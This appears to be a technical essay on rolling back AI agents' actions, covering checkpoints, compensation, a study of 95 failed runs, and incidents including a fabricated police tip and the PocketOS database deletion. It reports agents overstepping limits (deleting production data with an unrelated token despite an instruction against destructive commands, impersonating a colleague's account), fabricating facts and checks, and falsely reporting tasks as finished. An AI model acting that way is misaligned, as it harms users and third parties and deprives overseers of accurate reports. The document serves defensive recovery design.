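# Undoing the actions of AI agents: checkpoints, compensating actions and rollback at the gateway

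## What it takes to undo an agent's action

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps, choosing commands to run and services to use, and reading the results. Agents that write programs, run servers and maintain data change files, databases and accounts that other people depend on. Often nobody reviews each command first, and some of the changes are wrong. Long-established methods for rollback, which means returning a system to an earlier state, work well inside one machine or one database. But an agent's actions usually spread over several systems with different owners, and some of their effects reach people.

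### One wrong refund

For example, an online shop might use an agent to handle complaints. A customer who ordered two lamps at $40 each writes that one never arrived, although the order record shows two delivered. The agent should correct the record in the shop's remote database to one lamp delivered, write a short report to a file on the machine where it runs, refund $40 through a payment service, and email the customer. If the agent misreads the complaint and concludes that both lamps are missing, it sets the record to zero, repeats the mistake in the report, refunds $80, and emails the customer about an $80 refund.

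The model only produces text. A program around it, the harness, turns that text into actions. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the harness sends the model a context made up of instructions, earlier actions and their results. The model's output requests a tool, and this request is known as a tool call. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the context, and the loop starts again. The refund takes one tool call, with the order number and the amount as its inputs.

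The shop can also put a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway is a program that every tool call passes through, so it can record, hold or refuse a call, or reverse it later. The harness connects to the gateway as if it were the payment service, and the gateway passes the request on.

### Three kinds of state

The agent's work leaves traces in three places. The context now contains the statements that both lamps are missing and that the refund went through. The local state, meaning the files and running processes on the agent's machine, contains the report. The remote state, held by services that the agent reaches only through their interfaces, includes the order record, the payment and the email.

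Restoring one of the three leaves the other two unchanged. Guo and colleagues describe an agent that cleans up a database and writes a local report of its changes. If somebody restores only the report, it no longer matches the database. In the shop, restoring the local files removes the faulty report, but the record still shows zero lamps and the customer still has the $80. Restoring only the context can make matters worse, because the refund no longer appears there and the model may issue another. If the shop repairs only the database, the context still describes both lamps as missing, and the agent may base its next decision on that.

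Existing products differ in what they undo. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a programming agent, describes a rewind menu that can restore the conversation, the code, or both. Restoring the code reverses edits the agent made with its file-editing tools but not changes it made through shell commands, so a file deleted by a shell command stays deleted. Google's documentation for its Agent Development Kit describes a rewind that restores the state of a session but does not manage external dependencies. The log keeps the rewound requests but the model no longer receives them, so the shop's agent would continue without seeing the refund that is still in the log.

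Some tools save a whole sandbox, the isolated environment in which an agent's commands run. They restore running processes as well as files, but Guo and colleagues compared several and found that they could not restore remote services.

### The output commit problem

The gap between local and remote state is older than language models. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) explains it for programs that run on several machines, exchange messages and regularly save their states as checkpoints. Suppose one program sends a message, fails, and restarts from a checkpoint saved before it sent the message. The receiver now has the message, but the sender's restored state has no record of sending it. No correct run could produce that combination, so the receiver has to roll back too, and so may any program it has sent messages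 to since. Rollback spreads until all the states agree.

Rollback works only if every receiver can also roll back. A printer cannot take back a printed character, and a cash machine cannot recover the money it has handed out. Before a system sends output to the outside world, it must therefore make sure it can recover the state that produced the output, whatever fails afterwards. Otherwise it may restart with no record of something it has already sent. Elnozahy and colleagues call this the output commit problem.

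The shop's payment service is such an outside receiver, so restoring an earlier checkpoint does not reverse the payment. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, trace the limits of agent checkpoints to the output commit problem. They also note that one older family of recovery methods logs every unpredictable event so that a restarted program can repeat its earlier run exactly, whereas a restored agent writes its request anew. The new request may carry a different reference number, and the payment service then treats it as a new payment.

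The shop's problem is also harder than the classical one, in which the cash machine has paid out the right sum and the system only needs to keep a record of the payment through a crash. The shop's refund was for the wrong sum. A reliable record of the $80 can prevent a second refund, but it does not bring back the surplus $40.

### Preventive, forensic and corrective controls

The International Organization for Standardization's standard 27002 (ISO, 2022) classifies information security controls by when they act. Preventive controls are meant to stop an incident from occurring, detective controls act when one occurs, and corrective controls act afterwards. The standard labels logging as detective, backup as corrective, and monitoring as both. "Forensic" is a narrower word for the detective type, and it suits agents because much of the detection consists of reading records after an action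 has taken effect.

In the shop, a preventive control could be a gateway rule that refuses any refund above $50 without a person's approval. The rule would have stopped the $80 refund, but once that payment has gone out, it can only stop later ones.

The log of tool calls would be a forensic control. It lets the shop find out when the refund happened, which order it was for, and which complaint the agent had read, but it doesn't recover the money. With a corrective control, the shop cancels the refund if the payment service has not yet paid it out, or charges the $40 back to the customer if it has.

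A log entry stating that an agent updated an order record at 14:05 shows that the record changed, but not what it held before. If the entry also includes the earlier value, a program can restore it. Vanlightly (2025) recommends journals for this reason in *Remediation*, a blog post on recovering from agents' mistakes. A journal records each operation before it runs, which makes it possible to undo the operation or at least helps people repair the damage by hand.

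Research has paid little attention to rollback. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, found a rollback mechanism of any sort in only 27 of 435 works. The survey also covers work on memory and governance, so the figure measures research interest and is weak evidence of what commercial products can restore.

### Reversible, compensatable and irreversible actions

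How much a corrective control can achieve depends on the action. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) distinguishes three kinds of action within a database transaction, which is a group of actions that take effect together or not at all. Nobody needs to undo an "unprotected" action, such as work on a temporary file. The system can and must undo a "protected" action, such as an ordinary database update, if the transaction fails. A "real" action, such as operating a cash dispenser or an airplane wing, cannot be undone. Once a transaction is complete, only a further transaction, which Gray called a compensating transaction, can alter its effects. For example, an employer who has underpaid somebody makes a second payment for the difference.

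For agents, a closely related division into three classes is more useful:

- An action is reversible if some available operation puts the earlier state back. The change to the order record is reversible if the shop still has the old value.
- An action is compensatable if a new action can offset it. The shop can charge back $40 of the refund. The balance is then right, although both payments remain on the customer's statement.
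- An action is irreversible if no available operation can remove its effect or adequately offset it. An email that discloses another customer's home address is irreversible once somebody has read it.

The email announcing $80 is a borderline case. A second email can correct the figure, which will be enough for most customers but not for someone who has already spent the money.

Which class an action falls into depends on the circumstances as well as the command. A deletion, for example, can be reversed only if a copy of the data exists elsewhere. Vanlightly describes an agent that deletes a cloud server holding live customer data, a loss that may be permanent if there is no snapshot or backup. The copy has to be made before the deletion, and it has to survive whatever destroys the original. ISO advises organizations to keep backups at a remote location and to practise restoring them on a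 test system, because a failed restore over the original could permanently destroy the data.

Even undoing the small change to the order record takes preparation. Gray pointed out that accountants never alter their books. They mark the error and add a correcting entry, so the history stays complete. Disk-based computer systems moved away from this practice because overwriting data in place was faster. If the shop's database replaces "two" with "zero" and keeps no log or earlier version, somebody has to reconstruct the old value from the courier's papers.

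An action can also change class over time. The shop can cancel a refund that is still pending, but not one that has reached the customer's account. Saved copies also expire. By default, Claude Code deletes a session's file snapshots about 30 days after saving the last one.

### Five responses and what each one needs

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) stress in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that the possible responses to a failed action have different preconditions. Five matter most for undoing an agent's work.

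| Response | In the shop | Precondition |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | Send the refund request again after no answer came back | Evidence that the first request did not run, or a service that carries out repeated copies only once |
| Restore | Put back a saved copy of the report or the order record | An intact copy from before the error, and a working way to load it |
| Compensate | Charge back $40 of the $80 | An offsetting operation, and the details of the original payment |
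| Stage | Hold the refund and the email until a check has passed | An effect that can wait, and a check capable of finding the error |
| Escalate | Pass the case to an employee | A person with the authority, the information and the time to act |

Retrying helps when an action may not have happened, but it can't fix an action that was wrong. Repeating the $80 refund, for example, would double the damage. Even when an action seems to have failed, retrying is risky because the payment may have gone through and only the confirmation was lost. Services can guard against duplicate payments with an idempotency key, an identifier that lets them recognize a repeated request.

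Restoring the saved copy returns the order record to two lamps delivered, the value the customer complained about. Someone still has to complete the original task and redo any legitimate changes made to the record after the copy was saved.

Compensation can fail, as Wang and colleagues note. The customer's card may have expired, or the customer may dispute the new charge. When an agent has made several changes that build on one another, the compensations must run in the right order, normally the reverse of the original.

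Staging avoids these problems because the action's effects have not yet left the system. It must be in place before the agent acts, and it no longer helps once the effects are released. *Cordon* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a system built on staging, handles every released effect through audit or compensation. The quality of the check before release is just as important. In the shop example, the record, the report, the refund and the email all agree, so a check would have to compare them with the complaint to find anything wrong.

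An agent may not recognize its own mistake, which is a good reason to escalate the repair to an employee, even though escalation may look like the weakest of the five. Vanlightly recounts a case in which Google's Gemini CLI agent tried to create a folder, failed, and proceeded as if it had succeeded. It then moved a user's files one by one to the nonexistent folder, which destroyed them. When the user asked for the files back, the agent looked for them in that same folder. Similarly, the shop's agent would still have "both lamps missing" in its context, so it would have no reason to think that the refund needs correcting. An employee can go back to the complaint, if the log has enough detail to show what the agent did.

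### What a name adds to a backup

To restore a system, someone has to choose a point to return to. An ordinary backup has a timestamp, so they must first work out when the error occurred. That can take a long search through the logs if the agent made hundreds of calls. A named checkpoint has a label or description, such as "before the refund on the lamp order", so a person or a program can choose it by what it contains.

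The database system PostgreSQL offers both methods. According to its *Recovery Target Settings*, an administrator can recover to a restore point named in advance or to a given time. Claude Code lists its checkpoints by the user's prompts, which serve as rough descriptions. Planarian, a research system by Guo and colleagues, records more detail. Each saved point has a name, a time, a description of the state and an account of what happened when earlier attempts continued from there. This account helps whoever is choosing to avoid a point from which the work has already failed.

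Naming a checkpoint does not change what it covers. If a checkpoint named "before the refund" contains only local files, restoring it removes the report but does not reverse the payment. Someone also has to create the label before the trouble starts, whereas recovery by time can return to moments that nobody marked.

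## Why harmful actions are noticed late: a study of 95 failed runs

A checkpoint is useful only once somebody has noticed an error and knows roughly when it began. With agents, this often happens late. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues describe a test in a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent, which had administrator rights in the company chat, renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking Alex up. It then sent a question addressed to Alex to a different colleague and waited. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name.

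Only two of the agent's 98 actions changed anything outside the agent itself. One changed an account name, and the other sent a message to the wrong recipient. Evidence of the mistake appeared twice on the agent's screen but triggered no response during the run. Restoring a checkpoint of the agent's own state would not have brought back the old account name.

### Corpora and annotation

Wang and colleagues examined failed runs from two public collections to find out where such errors begin and what could catch them. The larger collection, Who&When, holds 184 failed attempts at questions that call for web searches, files and calculations. In 58 of them, the system was Magentic-One, whose orchestrator agent directs others that browse the web, read files, write code and run commands. In the other 126, a manager agent assembled a team of expert agents for each question. The second collection,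 MAD, contains logs from several multi-agent systems, many of them built for programming.

Anthropic's language model Claude annotated the runs. A separate instance read each run in full and filled in 38 fields under a written protocol. The record identifies the earliest error whose consequences reached the final failure, the step at which the failure became visible, any evidence against the error in between, and any response to it. Each step in the record has to point to a place in the log so that a reader can check it. The budget covered 96 runs, but one turned out to have a correct answer, so the results describe the other 95, of which 88 come from Who&When and 7 from MAD.

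A language model's reading of 95 logs needs some outside check, but Wang and colleagues have not yet had people annotate the same runs under the protocol. They did compare Claude's records with the labels in Who&When, where people had marked each run's decisive step, meaning the one whose correction would have avoided the failure. Claude placed the origin of the error within one step of that label in 59% of the 88 runs compared. It chose an earlier step than the label in 37 runs, usually because a plan or a list of facts already contained the wrong assumption that the decisive step relied on, and a later step in 11.

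### Early errors and unused evidence

In the Who&When runs, the error occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run, which would be step 9 of a 50-step run. The median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run. Many of these runs were short, so the gap was typically only five or six steps, but in one run it reached 126.

Most of the errors would not have stopped an ordinary program. In 40 of the 95 runs, an agent made a wrong decision despite having enough information. In 25, an agent made something up, such as a fact, a search result or a check it never ran. Some agents passed a placeholder to a tool where a real file path or access key belonged, and the tool reported success. A log of such a run shows a series of completed calls.

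In 68 runs (72%), something in the log contradicted the error before the failure. In 32 of these, the contradiction was in the log from the moment the agent went wrong. An agent used this evidence in only 7 runs. In another 41, at least one agent had received it but none mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. These 60 runs are 88% of the 68. In one of them, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

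Noticing the problem did not help much. In 29 runs (31%), an agent, a tool or a verifier flagged that something had gone wrong. Magentic-One's orchestrator, for example, keeps a progress ledger where it can record that the team is stuck in a loop. Agents responded in 34 runs, sometimes without an explicit flag, and mostly by replanning or retrying. Four responses removed part of the faulty state, but none removed all of it. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the loop, so the loop returned in another form.

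The choice of runs partly explains this result. Both collections contain only failures, so they exclude any run in which an agent caught its error and finished correctly. The protocol also traces an error that led to the failure, which leaves out errors that the agents repaired along the way. In most of the 11 runs where Claude chose a later step than the human label, the labelled step was a real error, but the agents had fixed it before a different error caused the failure. The figures therefore don't measure how often agents recover in general.

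### Why a restored agent often repeats the error

For each run, the annotator also judged whether restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough. It would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so a restored agent would have repeated the error. In the remaining four, the error had spread to state shared by several agents, which restoring one agent does not revert.

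The lamp example shows how a replay happens. Suppose the shop's agent has written a plan to refund both missing lamps, and somebody later restores the checkpoint from just before the refund. The harness reloads the context, including the plan, and the model requests $80 again. Restoring a checkpoint from before the plan can lead to the same mistake, because the same model reads the same complaint under the same instructions. Its output varies from run to run, so it may get the complaint right the second time, but nothing in the restored state makes that more likely. One way to improve its chances is to give the restored agent information about its earlier attempt, as Wang and colleagues say their recovery system AgentRewind does.

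In ten runs, the manager agent garbled the task description it gave its team of experts or replaced it with a different one. The experts never received the real question, so restoring any checkpoint of their work could not recover it.

Wang and colleagues also had the annotator list the controls that would have both detected the error and reached the state it affected. The annotator listed an independent judge, a second model that reads the evidence the working agent left unused, in 74% of runs. A written contract that fixes the task and its limits at the start was listed in 67%, and a rule to check beliefs against the environment before acting in 43%. Checkpoint-and-restore was listed in only one run, although a restore would have sufficed in 35, presumably because a checkpoint doesn't detect errors and something else has to raise the alarm first. All of these figures are judgments from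 reading logs, and nobody reran the agents with the controls in place.

The 95 runs provide no evidence about undoing outside effects, because no agent changed a shared or third-party system in any of them. In 92 runs, no agent touched such a system at all. Other research provides little of the missing evidence. *Always-On Agents* found 27 works with a rollback mechanism among the 435 it covers, but none of the 27 reports how often recovery succeeded after stored state had gone wrong, or what resources it required. The rollback category also combines three different operations, so the count does not show how many systems can reverse an action such as a payment.

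### A model with three states

How much would better recovery be worth? The simplest model of a long task allows for none. If each step is correct with probability 0.99 and a single wrong step ruins the task, the chance of success falls below one half at 69 steps. Wang and colleagues add the possibility of repair with a model in which a run is always in one of three states. A clean run contains no error. A contaminated run contains an error that somebody could still repair. A failed run is beyond repair. At each step the run moves between the states with fixed probabilities:

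| From | To clean | To contaminated | To failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 − q | q | 0 |
| Contaminated | r | 1 − r − b | b |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The chance that a step introduces an error is q. In a contaminated run, one that contains an error, r is the chance of recovering at each step and b is the chance that the error becomes irreparable. Wang and colleagues set b to 0.05 and q to 0.03, so a clean run picks up an error after about 33 steps on average.

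If r is 0, a contaminated run can only wait to fail, which takes 20 steps on average. After 100 steps, the probability that the run has not failed is about 0.1, and more than half of that belongs to runs that still contain an error. If r is 0.25, a contaminated run is five times as likely to recover at any step as to fail. Each error then ends in failure with probability 0.05 / (0.25 + 0.05), or one in six, instead of with certainty. Survival at 100 steps rises to about 0.6. The same equations give the values in between:

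| Recovery rate r | Not failed after 100 steps | Clean after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

Raising the recovery rate r from 0 to 0.05 nearly triples survival. Halving the error rate q, with no recovery, has the same effect.

Wang and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration rather than estimating them from runs. Their model also makes two simplifications that matter for rollback. It treats noticing an error and repairing it as one event, although the failed runs contain many errors that were noticed but never repaired. It also treats a repair as equally likely on the first contaminated step and the fiftieth, although in practice later work builds on the error and makes its cause harder to find.

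### Agents that inherit their own mistakes

*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests noticing an error separately from repairing it, in agents that operate a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse, keyboard and command line. The researchers joined small office and household tasks into longer ones, so that the output of one became the input of the next. They ran six agents on these longer tasks and kept the failed runs. They knew the correct value at every step, so they could trace each failure to the step that caused it, and human annotators then verified the result. In one run, the user wanted their usual order from a salad restaurant. The agent, running Moonshot AI's model Kimi-K3, failed to open the order history at step 3 and kept building on that mistake. The error surfaced at step 43, when the agent falsely reported that it had finished.

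The median error took 17 steps to become evident, and in 60% of the runs where the error became evident at all, it did so only at the final step. Most agent software keeps only the latest screenshots in the context (20 in this test), so the screenshot of the original mistake may be gone by then.

To measure recovery, Hu and colleagues replayed the failed runs to points between 0 and 25 steps after the error and let the same agent continue. The agent received the task and the earlier history but no warning that something was wrong. This produced 2,250 test states from 619 failed runs.

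The agents seldom noticed their errors. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, explicitly recognizing a problem in 44.0% of cases when it resumed five steps after the error. The other five agents stayed below 33% at every distance from the error. Skill at the tasks was a poor guide to how often an agent recognized errors. Kimi-K3 completed 66.9% of the tasks in a related benchmark when it started fresh, but it recognized at most 18.5% of the errors in its own failed runs. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since, so the best current figures may be higher.

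Agents usually failed to repair an error even when they noticed it. Averaged over the six agents, 15.6% of the runs with a recognized error ended in success, compared with 12.2% of the other runs. Agents often named the problem but left the affected files or records unchanged, or repaired only some of the consequences. With three attempts at each state, OpenAI's GPT 5.5 had the highest success rate, 25.5%.

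Errors became harder to repair as more steps passed, though sometimes easier to recognize. Between 20 and 25 steps after a mistake, its screenshot dropped out of the context, and GPT 5.5 recognized more errors (21.0%, up from 16.2%) but completed fewer tasks (18.9%, down from 25.5%). Hu and colleagues suggest that the consequences accumulate and become visible, but the model can no longer see the mistake that caused them. The comparison is approximate because fewer runs were long enough to supply the later states.

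Training can improve both abilities to some extent. Hu and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on 8,577 examples in which an agent takes over a faulty run and repairs it. After training, the model recognized 35.2% of the errors in its own failed runs, up from 19.9%. It still completed no task when it resumed 20 or more steps after the error.

*Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) similarly finds that computer-use agents lack both the tendency and the ability to recover on their own. Its test for a successful recovery is useful beyond these agents. A recovered state counts as equal to the intended one if the same later actions lead to the same outcomes from both. By that standard, the shop has not recovered if its order record looks right but a second refund request would still go through.

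### Checking before and after an action

If the agent doesn't notice its error, the people and programs around it have to, and the error may not be visible in any single call. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) point out in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that an agent can break a rule through a sequence of steps that are each permitted. Reading a customer database and sending an email are each harmless alone, but an email sent to an outsider after the database read may carry customer data out of the company. Ordinary access control allows or refuses each kind of action regardless of what came before, so an agent with both permissions can do both.

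Kaptein and colleagues therefore propose a check that runs outside the agent before each action. It computes the probability that the action would violate a policy, based on the agent's identity, its previous steps, the proposed action and the current state of the organization. The proposal is conceptual, and the paper reports no experiments. The check's usefulness would depend on the rules an organization writes.

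Checking an action before it runs can prevent harm, but the result isn't available yet, and each false alarm blocks legitimate work. Checking afterwards can use the result and doesn't slow the agent down, but by then the action has taken effect. An operator who receives only logs can only check afterwards, because the entries arrive after the calls have run. Cordon takes an intermediate approach and checks a whole task before releasing any of its outside effects.

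Many organizations would rather have a person approve each consequential action. Kaptein and colleagues regard this as valuable but limited. A large group of agents generates more requests than people can meaningfully review, and a reviewer facing a long history under time pressure may approve it without real scrutiny. The violation may also have happened before the request for approval. Extra attention does not always help. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed silent defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence about the particular task.

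Automated checks are also worse at catching errors that look like ordinary results. In tests by Kraishan, agents flagged a tool's explicit error message in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%.

Reading the log afterwards is slow and can mislead. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in runs that people had annotated, and the best model found it in fewer than a third of them, according to Wang and colleagues. People also make mistakes when they read logs. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in Who&When, the model provider's content filter cut off the orchestrator. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator for 21 of those 25 failures. Anyone relying on these labels would try to repair an agent that had not caused the final answer.

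### The false tip in Philadelphia

A case from 2026 shows how long the delay can be when an action reaches a real institution. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic ran an automated test on July 18 in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the model filled in and submitted the form for tips. It had made up an eyewitness account, Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account, submits false murder tip*.

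Anthropic notified the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip was submitted. Fortune reports that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The tip carried a spam label, which may have limited the harm.

Filling in a web form is an ordinary step for an agent whose task is to try out webpages, and the submission counted as a completed task. Someone checking the log would have noticed the problem only by reading the text of the form and knowing that it was false. Restoring the test machine could not have withdrawn the tip, because the police had it. The only option left was a compensating action, a message telling the police to disregard the tip, and any detective who read the tip before October would have read it without that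 message.

Anthropic disclosed the case on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, along with other unintended actions on real websites. It called their impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

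## PocketOS: a database and its backups deleted in nine seconds

Noticing an error early does not guarantee that it can be corrected. PocketOS is a small company whose software helps car rental firms manage reservations, payments and vehicles. In April 2026 an AI agent deleted its production database, the live one that customers depend on. The founder, Jer Crane, alerted the hosting company within ten minutes, but the data came back only about two days later.

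Crane published PocketOS's account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, on April 25, the day after the deletion. Railway, the host, responded with *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written by its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab. The two accounts agree on the command but differ on the credential and the backups.

Some press reports confuse the companies involved. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026, ABC News) calls the programming tool Cursor a Railway product, but Cursor and Railway are separate businesses. PocketOS ran its agent in Cursor, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model, and kept its data with Railway.

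### One request with a misplaced token

On Friday, April 24, the agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's test environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a credential that did not match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which Railway keeps a database. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports instead that PocketOS was using the agent on live infrastructure. Crane's first-hand account places the task in the test environment, though the agent did gain access to the live system during the task.

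The agent gained that access through an API token, a string of characters that a program sends to prove it may give commands. According to Crane, it found the token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane did not know that it could also delete volumes.

Crane writes that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also offered tokens for a single workspace or project, and that this one covered the whole account, but concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Both can be largely right. The narrower tokens limit where a program can act, and a project token can be confined to one environment, but Abdelwahab lists no token that limits which operations a program can perform. Only a separate login method for outside apps has such detailed permissions. PocketOS could probably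 have kept the token away from production, but it could not have limited the token to managing domains.

The agent sent one request containing the command `volumeDelete` and the volume's identifier. Railway's API, the interface through which programs send it commands, required only a valid token. It ran the deletion immediately, with no confirmation step. Crane says it took nine seconds.

Anyone who deleted the same volume through Railway's web dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it. Railway's staff knew about this difference. An employee explained that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent in *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about a volume another customer lost on April 13.

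### The backups and the recovery

Crane reports that the volume's backups disappeared with it, because Railway stored them in the same volume. Railway's documentation warned that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Abdelwahab instead says that the deletion also applied to the backups, which made them "look unavailable" in the dashboard. Railway separately keeps what it calls disaster backups for every customer at another site, in case of hardware failure or natural disaster. Neither Abdelwahab nor Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, specifies which copies supplied the recovered data.

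For two days this made little difference to PocketOS, because it could not reach any recent copy itself. When Crane first posted publicly about the deletion, Cooper replied that it should not be possible. But more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

PocketOS meanwhile loaded a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and the payment histories held by Stripe, a payment service. Because the backup was old, PocketOS's newest customers no longer had accounts in the database, but Stripe was still billing them.

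On Sunday, Crane and Cooper made direct contact, and Railway restored the data within 30 minutes, ending an outage of about two days. Leib quotes Crane on the timing and reports that Cooper confirmed it. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* dates Crane's announcement to Monday, April 27, perhaps because of a time-zone difference, and describes the recovery as apparently complete. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back. None of these accounts explains how PocketOS combined the recovered database with the bookings its customers had re-entered by hand over the weekend.

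### A full explanation and no data

The incident is unusually well documented. Crane published the request itself, with the volume's identifier shortened, and Railway confirmed it. Their accounts show which command ran, what it ran on, and under whose authority.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. It said it had neither checked whether the volume was shared with production nor read Railway's documentation, and that it had broken an instruction against destructive commands. Crane calls this a confession. A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, objected that a language model was only producing a plausible answer. The objection has some force. The model wrote the explanation after the event, and it may not describe what actually led to the request, so the request itself is firmer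 evidence.

Reservations appeared in the payment histories and confirmation emails but in neither record. The histories and emails were therefore more useful for repair, although nobody had kept them for that purpose.

The explanation did help Railway protect other customers. On May 1, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that volumes deleted through the API would stay recoverable for 48 hours, as volumes deleted through the dashboard already did. Railway also delayed deleting the backups and promised to make it clearer what each token can do. Cooper told ABC News that the improvements were in development before the incident.

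Crane had also asked for a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. Railway's announcements don't mention one. Several Hacker News commenters pointed out that an ordinary second step would do little, because an agent trying to delete the volume can send the second request too. Amazon's cloud service lets customers protect some resources from deletion with a setting, but a program with sufficient rights can switch the setting off and then delete the resource. A gateway could refuse the call. If it doesn't, recovery depends on a copy that the agent's credentials cannot delete.

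### Keeping a copy out of the agent's reach

Delayed deletion is the simplest way to provide such a copy. The service removes the data from normal use but keeps it for a fixed period, during which the owner can cancel the deletion. If Railway's API had worked this way in April, Crane could have undone the deletion from the dashboard on Friday afternoon without waiting for Railway's staff.

*Coding Agent Horror Stories*, a blog post by the software vendor Docker, describes a case in which a similar delay saved a family's photographs. A user named Davidov had given an agent permission to delete temporary Office files. The agent deleted a folder with 15 years of photos, using terminal commands that bypass the Mac's Trash. Davidov got them back because Apple's iCloud keeps deleted files for 30 days.

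The delay has drawbacks. The host has to store data that most customers meant to delete, and that data may still count against a customer's allowance. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a Railway user on the free plan could not reinstall a service because the old volume was still taking up space. Keeping data also conflicts with privacy when a person has asked a company to erase it.

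Forty-eight hours is also short. If an agent deletes a volume on a Friday evening and nobody checks until Monday, the waiting period will have run out. It gives no protection if the agent's token can end it early.

Delayed deletion of a volume also can't undo changes to the data inside it. If an agent empties every table in a database, the volume stays in place, so there is no volume deletion to undo. The owner then needs a backup from before the change.

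The backup should be under separate credentials. A backup program with permission to read the production database copies the data to storage, preferably at another company, where the agent's account can't delete or overwrite anything. The agent needs no access to the backups. According to a Hacker News commenter, Google's database service offers a more limited form of separation, since it can keep backups for some days after someone deletes the database they belong to.

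Separate storage adds a second bill and another account to manage. A company that backs up each night can also still lose a day's bookings. Above all, the agent must not have access to the backup account's token. If the token is in a file on the developer's machine, as the domain token was, the agent can use it in the same way. Some of Railway's customers decided the extra expense was worthwhile. After the incident, sungkhum asked in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* what Railway would change, and a participant in the thread had already added another backup to the standard ones.

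Even a protected copy may fail to load. In July 2026 a Railway customer accidentally deleted a development database and tried to recover it within the waiting period. According to *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, the volume attached to a service and its status read "Ready", but it still had a deletion date and the customer could not read the data. The only way to find such a problem in advance is to practise the whole restore, as ISO recommends, and check that the application works with the result. This takes staff time and a spare system, and it creates another copy of customer data that needs protection. By rehearsing, a company also learns how long recovery takes and whom it has to call, both of which PocketOS learned during the outage.

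### Later deletions

People reported the following cases, like the 2025 deletion on the programming platform Replit, because they went wrong. The cases therefore cannot be used to estimate how often agents delete data or how often a backup solves the problem.

| Deletion | Basis of the report | Backup | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| A website's database, July 2026 | One developer's Reddit post | Backups of some of the data | Most of the content, after rebuilding work |
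| A developer's 48,218 files, September 2026 | One developer's Reddit post, since deleted | No current remote copy | No recovery reported |
| A television season's final edit, October 2026 | Unnamed sources blame an agent; the broadcaster blames human error | A backup that failed | No edit, but the raw footage survived |

In the July case, an agent emptied a database without requesting a deletion. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that a developer had given Claude Opus 5 direct access to the live database of a personal website. The agent ran a command that compares versions of a database's structure. The command needs a scratch database, which it wipes before use, but the agent gave it the address of the live one. This reset all 22 tables. Two disappeared entirely because the command rebuilt the structure from outdated files that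 did not include them. The agent reported the damage within minutes and said it was at fault. The developer recovered most of the information from backups and other sources but still had to rebuild the site and refill its database.

The September deletion came from a cleanup script. Antipov (2026) reports in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* that a developer asked Claude Code to update a mirror, or second copy, of a project on a Windows computer. An existing script could not do this, so the agent wrote one that would delete the old mirror first. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. The script followed them into the working project and deleted the files there. The script logged 55,550 deletions, of which 7,332 belonged to the mirror. The developer attributes the other 48,218 to the working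 project.

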